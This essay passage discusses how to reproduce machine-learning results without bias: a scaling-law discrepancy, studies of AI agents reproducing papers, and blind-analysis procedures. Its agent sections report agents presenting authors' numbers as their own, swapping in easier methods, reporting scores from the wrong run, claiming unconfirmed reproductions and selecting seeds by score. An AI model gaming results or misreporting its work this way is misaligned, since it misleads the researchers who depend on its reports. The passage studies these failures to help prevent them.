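Kaplan and colleagues estimated that optimal model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.88, while Hoffmann and colleagues estimated an exponent of 0.5. With 100 times as much compute, the optimal model would be about 58 times as large under the first estimate and 10 times as large under the second. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tried to explain the difference in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*.

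They first reproduced the higher number by copying key parts of Kaplan and colleagues' procedure, including the parts they would go on to call mistakes. This is the restored bug put to good use. They then changed one thing at a time, on two collections of text:

| Setup | a on OpenWebText2 | a on RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Copy of Kaplan and colleagues' procedure | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Also count the computation in the last layer | 0.70 | 0.71 |
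| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Also lower the learning rate during training | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with a constant learning rate after warmup | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Every step moves a toward 0.5, which is what tuning toward agreement would look like, so the reasons matter.

Leaving the last layer out of the count makes the smallest model look about 16 times smaller than it is, but the largest only 8% smaller. Model size then seems to grow about 2,500-fold across the range instead of 174-fold, which makes *a* too high. Anyone could work out the direction of this error by arithmetic, without running an experiment, and counting the layer would be right even if it raised *a*.

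During warmup, the opening stretch of training, the learning rate rises from zero. Kaplan and colleagues used the same warmup, about 1.57 billion tokens, for every model. Porian and colleagues show that for the smaller models this was longer than the best entire training run, or nearly as long, so these models had to train on too much text just to finish the warmup. Making the warmup proportional to model size also lowered the small models' loss, which is an improvement whatever the value of a.

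The tuning in the last row deserves the most suspicion, since it involved choosing the learning rate, the batch size (how much text the model processes per adjustment) and another optimizer setting for each model size. Porian and colleagues chose these values to reduce the loss of small models, not to change a, and then extended the pattern to larger models. But the target did influence the tuning, because they tuned each model on 20 tokens of text per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' law recommends. This might have favoured settings that make that ratio look best. Porian and colleagues raise this problem themselves and argue that the effect is probably small, partly because the old settings had favoured models trained on more text per parameter, so those models had less to gain from the new settings.

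In the fourth row, Porian and colleagues tested Hoffmann and colleagues' suggestion that the learning rate schedule explained the disagreement. They reported that lowering the rate during training moved *a* only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they left the change out of the final setup although it went in the right direction. That makes this row the most reassuring. It is also the most awkward, because the change reduced the loss and so belonged in the setup by their own tuning standard. If it took another 0.03 off the tuned result, *a* on RefinedWeb would be about 0.47. That is only a guess, because the effects may not add up, and 0.47 would still be far closer to 0.5 than to 0.88. But the near-perfect 0.497 probably depends partly on which setup came last.

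Porian and colleagues went on checking after the numbers agreed:

- They had tuned only on RefinedWeb, and the same settings gave 0.52 on the other collection.
- Kaplan and colleagues had also published an adjusted estimate of 0.73, which tried to correct for their batch size. When Porian and colleagues kept the tuned optimizer but put the other two mistakes back, they got 0.717.
- They used their results to pick the size and settings for one larger model, with 901 million parameters, and its loss fell on the trend they had predicted.
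- They repeated the analysis with another reasonable definition of model size. The results were similar, though the new definition fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' law slightly less well. They admit that they can't say which definition is more appropriate.

The 0.717 is the most convincing of these checks because it is a second published number that the explanation had to match. But the checks mostly test whether the three explanations are correct, so a fourth mistake that pushed *a* below 0.5 could still have gone unnoticed.

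Pearce and Song separately identified the last layer as a cause, but they didn't find the warmup problem. When they tried to reproduce Kaplan and colleagues' law, they got about 0.73. That agrees with the adjusted estimate but not with the original 0.88, so whether they had a match depended on which of the two published numbers they took as the target.

Porian and colleagues also found errors that cancelled each other. The long warmup and large batches made the models' loss too high for the computation spent, while leaving the last layer out of the count made the computation look too small. When they plotted loss against computation, the curve from the original faulty procedure nearly matched the curve from the corrected one. A reproducer who compared only those curves would have seen excellent agreement and had no reason to look for any of the three mistakes.

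The 2025 repair of Kimi K2's tool calls in vLLM, described earlier, did not bring the result up to the published number. Two of the three faults were visible in the prompt itself, so recognizing them did not require knowing the target. The engineer published the lower number and explained the remaining gap.

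## What AI agents do when a reproduction misses

People who debug a reproduction eventually get tired or run out of time, but an AI agent can continue for as long as someone pays for it, and the price is low. An agent here is a language model that repeatedly runs commands, edits code and reads the output. In *RECLAIM*, the benchmark for agents that reproduce papers, an average attempt cost $12.21, including computing time. In the earlier seed example, thirty attempts were enough to match a wrong number 85% of the time. At the *RECLAIM* average, thirty attempts would cost about $370.

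Developers also train agents with rewards, and an agent rewarded for matching the published number would learn to stop once its result agreed. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) propose something close to this. They want researchers to publish packages of files that agents can run, with descriptions of the experiments in one folder and the exact results in another. An agent in training would see only the descriptions, so it couldn't copy the results, which would be used to determine its reward. The team tested whether such packages help agents reproduce papers (the success rate rose from 57.4% to 64.4%), but only suggested using them for training.

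An agent that can't see the published number can't stop when its result matches, but rewarding matches could still teach it to report only its best seed. Suppose that authors run ten seeds and publish the best score, and that the tolerance is half a standard deviation. An agent with perfectly faithful code will match about 15% of the time if it reports a single run, about 5% if it averages ten runs, and about 46% if it reports the best of ten. Training would therefore favour agents that report their best seed, as the authors did, and would give the least reward to those that report the honest average.

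### A hundred papers with fixed targets

*RECLAIM* uses 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine learning conference, with one target result per paper chosen before any agent started. Each target comes from the experiment that needs the least compute but still supports the paper's central claim. For 62 papers, the target is a single value, which the agent has to match within the authors' stated tolerance, or within 5% if they state none. Most of the other targets require the method to beat a baseline or clear a threshold. A 5% tolerance is generous, since the classifier that scored 75.5% instead of 78.0% would pass.

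Four agents attempted each paper once, with a fixed allowance of processor time and up to 300 rounds of commands. Another model, Claude Sonnet 5, then audited the attempts. It traced each reported number to the command that produced it, checked that the agent had run the right experiment, and sometimes recalculated the score from saved outputs. These are the reproductions it confirmed:

| Agent | Code, data and weights released | No weights released | No code released | Total |
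|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14 of 34 | 9 of 33 | 4 of 33 | 27 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 9 of 34 | 9 of 33 | 5 of 33 | 23 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 5 of 34 | 6 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 13 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3 of 34 | 5 of 33 | 2 of 33 | 10 |

The agents claimed 128 reproductions, and the auditor confirmed 73. The difference understates how often the agents were wrong, because they also failed to claim some successful runs. MiniMax claimed 43 reproductions and had 10 confirmed, while DeepSeek claimed 19 and had 27 confirmed. The three agents other than DeepSeek made 109 claims but had only 46 confirmed runs. So even if every DeepSeek claim was correct, at least 63 of the 128 claims, about half, failed the audit.

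The auditor makes mistakes too. Three people graded the same runs without seeing its verdicts, and measured against their grades, it had an F1 score of 0.82 (1 is perfect) at identifying which runs were reproductions. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini as agents because of the cost, so the results provide little evidence about what the strongest models do after a miss.

### What the agents knew about the target

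Each agent in *RECLAIM* received the target's metric and value but had to work out from the paper which settings produced that value. Most human reproducers are in the same position.

The instructions also told agents to debug after a miss, checking the authors' scoring code first, then the settings, seed, precision and data. If the same error survived about three genuinely different fixes, agents were to change strategy or wind down. They were not allowed to loosen the tolerance, or to count one lucky seed as a reproduction when the paper reported an average.

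The agents' instructions contain no equivalent rule to start debugging when a result matches the published number. An agent should be suspicious if a single result beats a number that the authors had selected as their best. Otherwise, a correct, cheap run is good enough, and the agent should not add seeds just to spend its budget. This is a sensible way to save money, but it makes selective debugging part of the task, so if these agents checked misses harder than matches, they were following their instructions.

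The audit partly makes up for this because it is strictest with successful runs. The auditor starts from a score of zero and looks for reasons to reject the number. But it mainly checks for copied numbers, wrong datasets and substituted experiments, and it never reruns the experiment, so two accidental bugs that cancel each other out could easily go undetected. The auditor is also asked to note whether a result varies with the seed, but a single unseeded run within the tolerance still scores 9 out of 10 and counts as reproduced.

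### Giving up with most of the budget left

The agents in *RECLAIM* mostly stopped early instead of tuning until they matched the published number, even though they could easily retry. Failed attempts used an average of 29% of their available processor time. On the papers that required the most computation, the agents used 6.2% of the time available and reproduced one result in 48 attempts.

One of MiniMax's runs is typical. The target was an accuracy of about 46% on arithmetic word problems, and the agent got 39%. It had noticed that the authors' file contained 200 test problems although the paper mentions 300, and it considered rerunning on the full set. The rerun would have taken about 2 of its remaining 31 hours of processor time, but the agent decided to report the 39% and finished after 17 rounds.

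That report was honest and showed no sign that the agent had tuned toward agreement. But the agent left its explanation for the miss untested, although its instructions were to make one attempt at any fix it had already named. A miss that nobody has investigated is weak evidence against a paper, because it may well come from a bug in the rerun.

The 29% needs some care because it covers all failures. In 68 of the 400 attempts, the agent had no miss to respond to because it never started the experiment, got stuck installing software, or failed before it had a number. Processor time is also a poor measure of tuning, because an agent can try a dozen ways of scoring a finished model and use hardly any.

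The most relevant runs are the 76 in which the agent followed the right procedure and measured the right quantity but landed outside the tolerance. The team could not tell whether these misses came from the agent's mistakes, the seed or the hardware, because nobody had reproduced the papers by hand on the same computers. The published number could also be wrong. These misses were more common when the agent had to train the model itself (37 of 132 attempts) than when it could use the authors' trained weights (24 of 136). Either seed variance or the extra opportunities for error in training would produce that pattern.

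### Copied numbers and swapped methods

In nine runs, an agent ran the right experiment and got a number that missed, then reported a number from the authors' files that passed. This is possible only when files have been released, so the rate should be calculated from the 268 attempts on papers with code, which gives about 3%. The *RECLAIM* auditor gave a run zero if the agent presented such a number as its own measurement. If the agent disclosed where the number came from, the run could earn up to 4 points but did not count as a reproduction.

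Other agents measured correctly but changed what they were measuring. One paper claims that a language model produces text 1.20 times as fast when some of its attention layers, the parts that relate words to one another, are replaced with a calculation that needs less computation. MiniMax first implemented this faithfully and did not reach that speedup. It then made those layers return zeros, which is faster still because they no longer calculate anything. It disclosed in its report that this skipped the calculation the paper is about.

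Muse Spark did something similar with a paper on training compressed networks. When it coded the paper's update rule literally, the network got about 12% of CIFAR-10 pictures right after two passes through the data, barely better than guessing among ten labels. The agent didn't find out whether the paper's formula contains a mistake or it had misread the formula. It switched to a standard optimizer, reached 89.26% and reported that it had reproduced the published 79.01%. According to the auditor, the agent had run the baseline that the paper argues against.

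The auditor disqualified both runs. They are among ten that the team selected to illustrate different behaviours, so they don't show how common such swaps are. The team labelled 46 runs as "wrong experiment", but that group includes runs in which the agent chose an easier experiment before it had any score.

### How the successful runs checked their work

The most common process failure in *RECLAIM*, seen in 63 runs, was writing part of the method from scratch and never comparing it with anything in the paper. MiniMax, for example, rebuilt a method for recognising rare objects, with a target of 65.9%. Its ordinary baseline scored 54.2%, while the paper lists 61.4% in the same table as the target. This gap showed that something more basic was wrong, but the agent printed both numbers, carried on, and ended with 40.8% for the full method.

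Successful agents that had to rebuild a method tested the rebuilt part against some quantity in the paper before they spent much computing time. This uses published numbers, but not the one that decides whether the reproduction is a match, so the agent can find errors without steering toward the target. Most successful runs avoided the problem by using the authors' own program. The team found that 58 of the 73 did so, compared with 160 of 299 failed runs. (Part of that difference arises because agents without released code had no such program to run and failed more often anyway.)

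Agents can also find bugs before any result has missed. A paper on predicting links in networks sets a quantity called gamma to 0.9, but its released training script never passes that value to the model, which silently uses 0.5. Muse Spark noticed this while reading the code and fixed it before training anything. Five seeds then averaged 98.90, compared with the published 98.89. By the standards of the previous section, this repair is about as clean as possible, because the agent had no score that could have influenced it.

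In a DeepSeek run, the agent showed the same discipline. It replaced an attention routine that wouldn't install, and the training loss became invalid. It compared the substitute with a simple hand-written version on a tiny input and found that the two gave "true" and "false" opposite meanings. After the agent fixed this, the loss matched the original routine's. The full reproduction still failed, and the agent reported that.

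### A match that a missing method would also have passed

One confirmed reproduction shows that a match can mean little. The paper proposes LayerNorm Scaling, which changes how a language model rescales its internal signals. It reports a perplexity of 25.76 with the method and 26.73 without it. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

DeepSeek compared the released code with an older copy in the paper's supplement and found that a capitalization mismatch kept the method from ever switching on. It fixed the bug, confirmed that the model's outputs changed, and trained the model with and without the method. It got 24.93 with the method and 25.07 without it. The *RECLAIM* auditor scored this 8 out of 10, which counts as a reproduction.

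The agent's work was careful, and its perplexity of 24.93 is within 5% of the 25.76 target. But the method improved perplexity by 0.97 in the paper and by 0.14 in the rerun. The auditor attributed the smaller improvement to using one seed, which may be right. The tolerance is a bigger problem. Five percent of the target is 1.29, so both the paper's baseline, at 26.73, and the agent's baseline would have counted as successful reproductions of the method. An agent that had trained the ordinary model by mistake would have seen a match and had no reason to look for the bug.

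### Thousands of logbooks from ICML

The largest trial of agent reproduction was a public challenge on papers from ICML 2026. It ran from 15 July to 2 August, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026). Participants assigned a paper to their own coding agents and published a logbook of the agents' work. The challenge welcomed independent attempts on the same paper. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports that 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers containing 35,908 claims.

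An automated judge verified at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 266 of them. In 23% of the papers, at least one claim was falsified or contested. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, almost as many as were fully reproduced. If only one team had tried each of those papers, its result would have gone unchallenged.

With about three logbooks per paper, "at least one" is also easier to meet, just as trying more seeds makes a match more likely. The 51% and the 23% would both tend to rise with more attempts, even if no paper changed.

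The organisers checked claimed falsifications more strictly than claimed confirmations. *RECLAIM* says they re-verified every claimed falsification, and Abid reports that some of these turned out to be wrong. For confirmations, Hugging Face describes the automated judge, which was instructed to distrust each agent's assessment of its own work, and a check by the organisers on the prize winners.

This policy is selective debugging by the organisers, though there are good reasons for it. A public claim that a paper is wrong can hurt its authors, and a miss is more likely than a match to come from faulty code. A $500 prize for the best falsification also gave participants a reason to want misses. The organisers' review removed mistaken falsifications from the count, but the same review of the 266 full reproductions would probably have removed some of those too, so the totals are biased in favour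 of the published papers.

The rules for agents did little to define what counts as a match. Under Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide that agents followed, they should run at least one substantial experiment per claim where feasible and must label small-scale tests as toys. The guide's sample log entry lists a measured 0.841 against a reported 0.843, with the difference described as "within noise". But agents aren't asked to repeat runs with different seeds, and they can't estimate the noise from one run.

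The challenge still found real errors, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function that differed between the theory and the code, and scores distorted by padding (filler that makes texts equally long). Authors confirmed several of the findings and began making corrections. An agent that gave up quickly or stopped at the first match would probably have missed some of these errors.

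### Real numbers from the wrong run

*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) tested the usual assumption that when an agent's report contains an unsupported number, the agent made it up. The study used a benchmark in which nine agents wrote papers on fifteen open scientific problems. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed the benchmark's integrity check. The researchers took 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers and searched the agents' files for the source of each one.

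About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the agent's output would accept 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

An agent that has tried twenty settings has twenty scores on disk, and one of them may well be near 78.0%. If the agent reports that score as the result of the faithful run, the reproduction is false even though the score came from a real run. The proportion alone doesn't show whether an agent confused two runs or picked the more flattering one. Confusion should make the reported result worse about as often as it makes it better, so errors that mostly improve the result would suggest picking.

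Qwen's run on a route-planning paper in *RECLAIM* looks more like confusion. The target was an error of 3.25% with one option off. A bug in the released script left the option on even when it was set to "False", so the agent got 2.86%, the paper's figure with the option on. The agent correctly diagnosed the bug, but then wrote in the next round that it was running with the option off, and reported that it had reproduced the result.

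The integrity verdicts depend on which model is judging. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a second model regrade 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the first. They also describe two results that suggest worse behaviour. In MLR-Bench, another test of research agents, about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid results. In InnovationEval, agents made many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best one for each dataset, often without disclosing the selection. The agents' transcripts show that they knew they were doing this, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the evaluator removed the selection.

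*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between what agents reported and what their logs showed. In 119 runs where agents tried to improve language models, chip designs or training speed, only 16% to 29% of the claimed improvements were real. This study did include Claude and GPT models.

Shi and colleagues classify choosing a seed by its score as reward hacking, which means breaking an evaluation's rules to get a better result. A run with k instances of it scores 1/(1 + k), so a clean run scores 1 and a run with one instance scores 0.5. On the language-model tasks, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.83 over 12 runs, the same average it would get if four runs had one instance each and the other eight had none. These scores also count other violations, such as training on test questions, so they can't show how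 often agents choose seeds by score.

### Agents that dropped their best claims

Agents do not always push results in the flattering direction, and two case studies found the opposite. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. It had six days and $3,000 of model use for each paper, and the papers' authors graded what it wrote.

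The researchers read the logs and code for signs that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results, and found none. To their surprise, the agents tended to start with more marketable claims and then abandon them for negative results. One agent ran an experiment that a person hoping to publish might have skipped. It made the comparison with a rival method fairer by giving both the same training budget, and the result overturned the agent's own headline claim.

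Before the runs, Kirgis et al. surveyed twelve colleagues, and ten correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts that a skilled researcher would avoid. The agents dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and one that had planned 42 hours of exploration settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. The original authors rejected both papers. Although the agents hid no data, one author thought the results were clearly a product of "post hoc choices".

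Another episode is harder to interpret. An agent had committed to a negative finding when a test on a second model seemed to reverse it. The agent checked the statistics and found an error, and the negative finding still held. This could be selective debugging, since the new result contradicted a paper the agent had already begun writing. But a positive result would have been easier to publish, so the agent also had some reason to want the result it was checking. To tell, we would need to know whether it checked the results that supported the negative finding as carefully.

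These agents had no published number to match, so the case studies can't show what the same model would do with one. The agents in *RECLAIM* gave up early, and the agents here settled early for a negative finding. Both may have happened because an agent stops once it has something to report. If so, an agent given a target would find it easiest to stop once its result matched. This is speculation from two papers, although a later run on one of them with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same failings.

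### Debugging after a match

None of these studies measures whether agents keep looking for errors once the numbers agree. *RECLAIM* checks where a matching number came from, and the ICML judge checks the logbook, but neither compares how hard agents search after a match and after a miss. The nearest evidence comes from MirrorCode, a benchmark cited in *RECLAIM*, though it uses software tests rather than published scores. Agents in MirrorCode rebuild whole programs from the programs' behaviour. They submitted their work once the visible tests passed, and 97.4% of runs ended with more than half of the token budget unused.

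The *RECLAIM* team has released its graded transcripts, so someone could find the first score in each run and count the checks that follow it. The instructions require debugging only after a miss, which would complicate a comparison between runs that missed and runs that matched. The count also wouldn't show how many bugs remained. To measure that, an experimenter would have to plant some errors that raise the score and others that lower it, then see which ones the agents remove before they report a match.

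## Procedures that stop the target from ending the search

The most direct way to keep a researcher from ending the search on reaching 78.0% is to hide the researcher's own score until the search is over. Particle physicists call this blind analysis, and it is their main defence against the habit Barlow described. Roodman justifies it in *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* on the grounds that a result's agreement with earlier ones "contains no real information about the internal correctness of the measurement".

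### Hiding the score

Roodman's example for a single precise number is the KTeV experiment. It measured ε′/ε, a tiny quantity that describes a difference between matter and antimatter in the decay of particles called kaons. The team's program never displayed the quantity itself. It displayed

hidden value = (1 or −1) × true value + C

A random number generator chose C, and the sign was also random. The physicists knew neither, so they could see how far a correction moved the result, but not in which direction or how close the result was to anybody's prediction. They revealed the true value one week before announcing it.

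A script could do the same for the classifier. With a sign of −1 and C = 112.3, it would show an accuracy of 75.5% as 36.8. If a repair raised accuracy to 76.7%, the displayed value would fall to 35.6, and the researcher would learn only the size of the change, 1.2 points.

Unfortunately, this disguise is easy to see through in machine learning. A model that has trained for one pass through the data will score worse than a fully trained one, so comparing the two gives away the sign. The shuffled-label check, which should give about 50%, then reveals C. These are ordinary debugging checks, and a researcher could break the blinding with them by accident. It is safer to show no score at all:

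1. A second person takes away the test labels and the scoring code. They also hide validation scores, which are usually close to the test score.
2. The researcher writes down the tolerance, the seeds for the final runs and a value for every setting the paper leaves open.
3. The researcher debugs with everything else, such as the pictures, the training labels and the gradients. The second person runs checks like the shuffled labels and answers only "pass" or "fail".
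4. The researcher freezes the code and settings.
5. The second person runs the frozen code with the listed seeds and releases all the scores at once.

A locked script can replace the second person if the researcher can't easily get around it.

The researcher has read the paper and knows the 78.0% target, but can't steer toward it without knowing their own result. (Physicists usually know the earlier measurements too.) Cutting the results out of the paper is a weaker solution because it works only for someone who hasn't already read it, and a language model may have learned the number in training.

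The paper's other numbers are harder to handle, because a researcher whose baseline gets 73.5% when the paper lists 76.0% can guess that their main score is low too. But comparing baselines is a very good way to find bugs, so a sensible compromise is to leave the baseline visible, hide the main score, and disclose this when reporting the result.

### Freezing the code and opening the result

Freezing only works if other people can tell that nothing changed afterwards. In *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a language-model study, the researchers recorded a SHA256 hash for the plan and for every script. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and their analysis stops if a script no longer matches its hash. They admit that only their private repository records when the freeze happened. A public registry would provide an independent date. *Preregistering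 NLP Research* (2021) lists questions for people registering a reproduction.

The freeze should cover even settings that look too small to matter. In *Blind Analyses*, a talk to physicists, Oser (2010) describes a fictional student looking for a new particle. The student filters the data on ten measurements. Simulations put the best cutoff for each near 0.9 but are not precise enough to separate 0.88 from 0.92, so he picks whichever value in that range gives the strongest signal. In 1,000 simulated datasets with no particle in them, this tuning raised the chance of a "three sigma" signal from 0.2% to 4.5%.

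Physicists disagree slightly about what they may change in an analysis after seeing the result. *Reproducibility and Replication of Experimental Particle Physics Results* (2020) says an analysis is fully blind only if the collaboration agrees to accept the result without changing any step. *Statistical Issues in Neutrino Physics Analyses* (2016) gives a looser, unwritten rule that you change nothing unless people would think you stupid not to.

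Oser's advice is more useful because it covers what to do after finding a mistake. Oser says researchers should publish the blind result, explain what was wrong with it, and give the corrected result, clearly labeled as not blind. Before opening the result, they should also decide which checks they will make afterward. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) similarly argues that departures from a plan don't invalidate a study if the researchers state them. Participants in the 2023 study struggled to turn a general prediction problem into a concrete plan. A reproducer should find this easier because the original paper has already made most of the choices.

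### Whether blinding gets in the way

Golub (2023), in *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, argues that blinding does more harm than good, because many systematic errors come to light only during measurement and analysis, and hiding the result can severely hamper the search for them. KTeV had to drop the random sign early because its physicists couldn't evaluate their systematic errors without knowing which way each correction moved the result.

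Golub also mentions a group searching for a rare particle decay that missed a signal it could have seen on the first day. But according to the physicist, the group was looking in the wrong place because an earlier experiment had reported that the decay was at least a hundred times rarer than it really was. I think this is a better argument against trusting published numbers than against blinding.

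The objection about systematic errors is stronger for machine learning than for physics, because a score is often the quickest sign that something is broken. In the earlier case of the mislabelled validation images, a blinded researcher would not have seen that the loss was far too high and might not have thought to print the labels.

Most of this would be fixed if, before the first run, the second person agreed to say so whenever the score is more than 15 points above or below the target. This would reveal a serious error without revealing whether an ordinary score is a match. Checking only for low scores would catch scrambled labels but miss a leak that pushes accuracy to 97%. The check won't help with a bug worth 2 points, and Golub is right that the researcher loses information there, but a gap that small is ambiguous anyway.

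Golub also complains that physicists have little evidence of the bias that blinding is supposed to prevent. Oser shows the history of four particle properties, in which new measurements agreed much better with the average at the time than with the value physicists eventually accepted. Golub replies that the big shifts came with much more accurate techniques. That is a fair alternative explanation, since experiments that share a technique can share its mistakes.

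A case from the 1980s gives more direct evidence, though it is only a single case. William Fairbank's group reported electric charges of one-third of an electron's, and the physicist Luis Alvarez suggested adding secret random numbers to the measured charges until the analysis was finished. Oser reports that when the group tried this on new data, it no longer found the fractional charges.

### Blind analysis in computing

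In *Using Blind Analysis for Software Engineering Experiments*, Sigweni and Shepperd (2015) tried blinding on a comparison of four methods for predicting how much work a software project will take. Sigweni had proposed one of the methods, FSW. Shepperd chose the data, 405 Finnish projects, without knowing which methods Sigweni would test. Sigweni ran the methods, replaced their names with PS1 to PS4, and gave Shepperd only the size of each prediction error. The predictions themselves would have identified one method, which predicts the same average for every project. Shepperd finished the statistics before Sigweni revealed the names.

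FSW clearly beat two of the other methods, but its difference from the third, FSS, was not significant (p = 0.954). Shepperd had compared medians, mainly because that is common practice. When the two researchers instead compared averages that excluded the highest and lowest 20% of values, FSW was significantly better than FSS (p close to 0). Both analyses are defensible, but an analyst who knew that FSW was a colleague's new method would have had a reason to prefer the second.

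Sigweni and Shepperd found the procedure easy to carry out, but they acknowledge that they ran only one experiment, with no control group, so the experiment doesn't show that blinding reduces bias. Researchers interviewed for *Researcher Bias in Software Engineering Experiments* (2020) thought blind analysis looked useful, but the study concluded that evidence of its effectiveness would encourage people to adopt it.

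Swapping the names of the methods works when a reproduction compares a new method with a baseline, because the analyst can't tell which one to favour. It doesn't help when the reproduction has a single score to compare with a published target. In that case, the target has to stay completely hidden from the analyst.

AI agents can also work blind. *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (Moreno, Bright-Thonney and colleagues, 2026) describes Claude agents that analyse archived collider data, partly to repeat published measurements. The agents develop the analysis on simulated data, then run it on a random 10% of the real data from the region where the signal should appear. They then stop while a person reads a draft and a seven-item checklist, which includes whether the method recovers artificial signals, and decides whether they may see the rest. The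 agents record failed approaches in a log that they can add to but not edit.

This design has two weaknesses for a reproduction. First, an agent can disobey the rule against looking at the hidden data, so the test labels should be on a computer it can't reach. Second, a person who sees the 10% look will often notice a 2.5-point gap, because the accuracy on 1,000 of 10,000 test pictures is typically within about 1.3 points of the accuracy on all of them. That person can then send the analysis back for changes.

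### Checking as hard after a match

A researcher who can't arrange blinding can still decide in advance how much checking to do. Oser recommends listing every check you would make if the answer came out absurd, then making all of them before you know the answer.

Before the first run of the classifier, the researcher lists checks by imagining two absurd scores. If it scored 55%, they would look for wrong labels, bad cropping and too little training. If it scored 99%, they would look for test pictures in the training data, or for code that computes the score on the training set. A list made only after a low score will probably leave out the checks for a high one. The researcher then gives each check a time limit, perhaps three days in total, and finishes the list even if the first run scores exactly 78.0%.

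Some good checks don't involve a score. *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026) describes a project to speed up the training of a small language model. Its author required every change to the network's design to leave the untrained model's output numerically unchanged. A change that fails this test has an unintended effect, whatever it does to the final score.

In the earlier example with three bugs, worth −1.5, −1.0 and +2.0 points, stopping at a match gave an average of 76.7 instead of the correct 76.0. Suppose instead that the researcher completes the list and finds each bug 80% of the time. The undiscovered bugs shift the average by 0.2 × (−0.5) = −0.1, to 75.9. This is still slightly wrong, but it would be the same whether the published number was 78.0, 74.0 or 90.0.

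Doing the full list after every match means many searches that find nothing. In the earlier example of 100 reproductions, 59 matched and only three of those had a bug. Checking all 59 would uncover 2.4 bugs on average, or one for every 25 searches, compared with one for every two searches after a miss. If half of all buggy reproductions match because they share the original's bugs, checking matches would uncover one bug for every six searches. Someone with many papers to reproduce could reasonably do the full list on a random sample of the matches, as long as they report the two groups separately.

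Having a second team repeat the work doesn't replace the list. Oser points out that if the first team is wrong, the second may consider itself finished when it gets the same answer.

### A declared number of runs

Blinding and checklists don't account for lucky seeds, so the researcher also chooses the seeds before starting, runs every one and reports every score. Machine learning competitions have had to write similar rules because entrants have an obvious reason to submit a lucky run.

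DAWNBench, a contest in fast training, required 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10. According to Picard, entrants had to submit 50 runs, and at least half had to score over 94%. A method that passes 94% in one run out of ten is almost certain to pass at least once in 50 runs, but has practically no chance of passing 25 times. A method that passes in 40% of runs would still qualify about one time in ten. In one good entry, 41 of the 50 runs passed, and the scores ranged from 93.7% to 94.5%. *94% on CIFAR-10 in 3.29 Seconds on a Single GPU* (2024) uses the same target but requires the average of repeated runs to reach it.

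The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model to a loss of 3.28 as quickly as possible. The rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues, 2024) require enough runs to show at p < 0.01 that the average loss is no higher than 3.28. With eight runs, the average has to beat the target by about one standard deviation. As stated, the rule doesn't stop entrants from adding runs until the test comes out significant, or from leaving out bad ones. Declaring the number of runs beforehand would prevent both.

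The speedrun waives the test for entries that only make the software run faster, because these shouldn't affect the loss. Two such records, and probably two more, turned out to average 3.281, which is 0.001 above the target. This was discovered only because a contributor later ran statistical tests that the rules didn't require. The excess is small. *modded nanoGPT WR*, which worked on a later version, put the noise in an average of eight runs at about 0.0014. The organiser thinks the cause was a separate change that he had made and expected to be harmless. He left the records in place and published his reasons.

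A similar contest adds to this rule. Its *record submissions* page lists a minimum improvement of 0.005 as well as p < 0.01, which makes it harder to set a record with a string of small lucky gains. Prime Intellect, which has set AI agents to work on a speedrun, says results there must clear a statistical noise floor "to prevent seed hacking".

MLPerf, an industry benchmark, measures how long a computer system takes to train a model to a set quality. *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (Mattson, Cheng and colleagues, 2019) describes a version in which entrants submit five runs for vision tasks and ten for others. The organisers drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. Dropping runs is harmless here because the rule was set before the results were known and removes one run from each end. Entrants may tune only certain hyperparameters, and the organisers publish the training logs.

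MLPerf stops on agreement by design, since each run ends when the model reaches the target. A noisy score could therefore end a run early by luck. Partly for this reason, Mattson and colleagues set high targets, which models reach late in training, when scores vary less. MLCommons' *Contributing* guide for new MLPerf tasks requires all of about 10 to 100 trial seeds to reach the proposed target. It asks for ten runs per entry on most tasks but only three for a model with 405 billion parameters, because the runs are so expensive.

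A reproducer needs a different rule from the one used in these contests, because the average has to be *near* the target, not just past it. One option is to call the result a match only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the average lies within the tolerance. With a standard deviation of 1 point and a tolerance of half a point, that takes at least 18 runs, even if the average is exactly 78.0%. This takes a lot of compute, but fewer runs can't support a claim of agreement that precise.

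### More data only after a failure

A rule can treat misses and matches differently and still be sound if the researcher writes it down in advance. *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science* (Camerer, Dreber and colleagues, 2018) reports replications of 21 experiments. *The 90x75x50 heuristic* (Simonsohn, 2016) describes the plan for them. The researchers would first recruit enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect 75% as large as the original. If the result wasn't significant, they would try again with enough people to detect an effect half as large.

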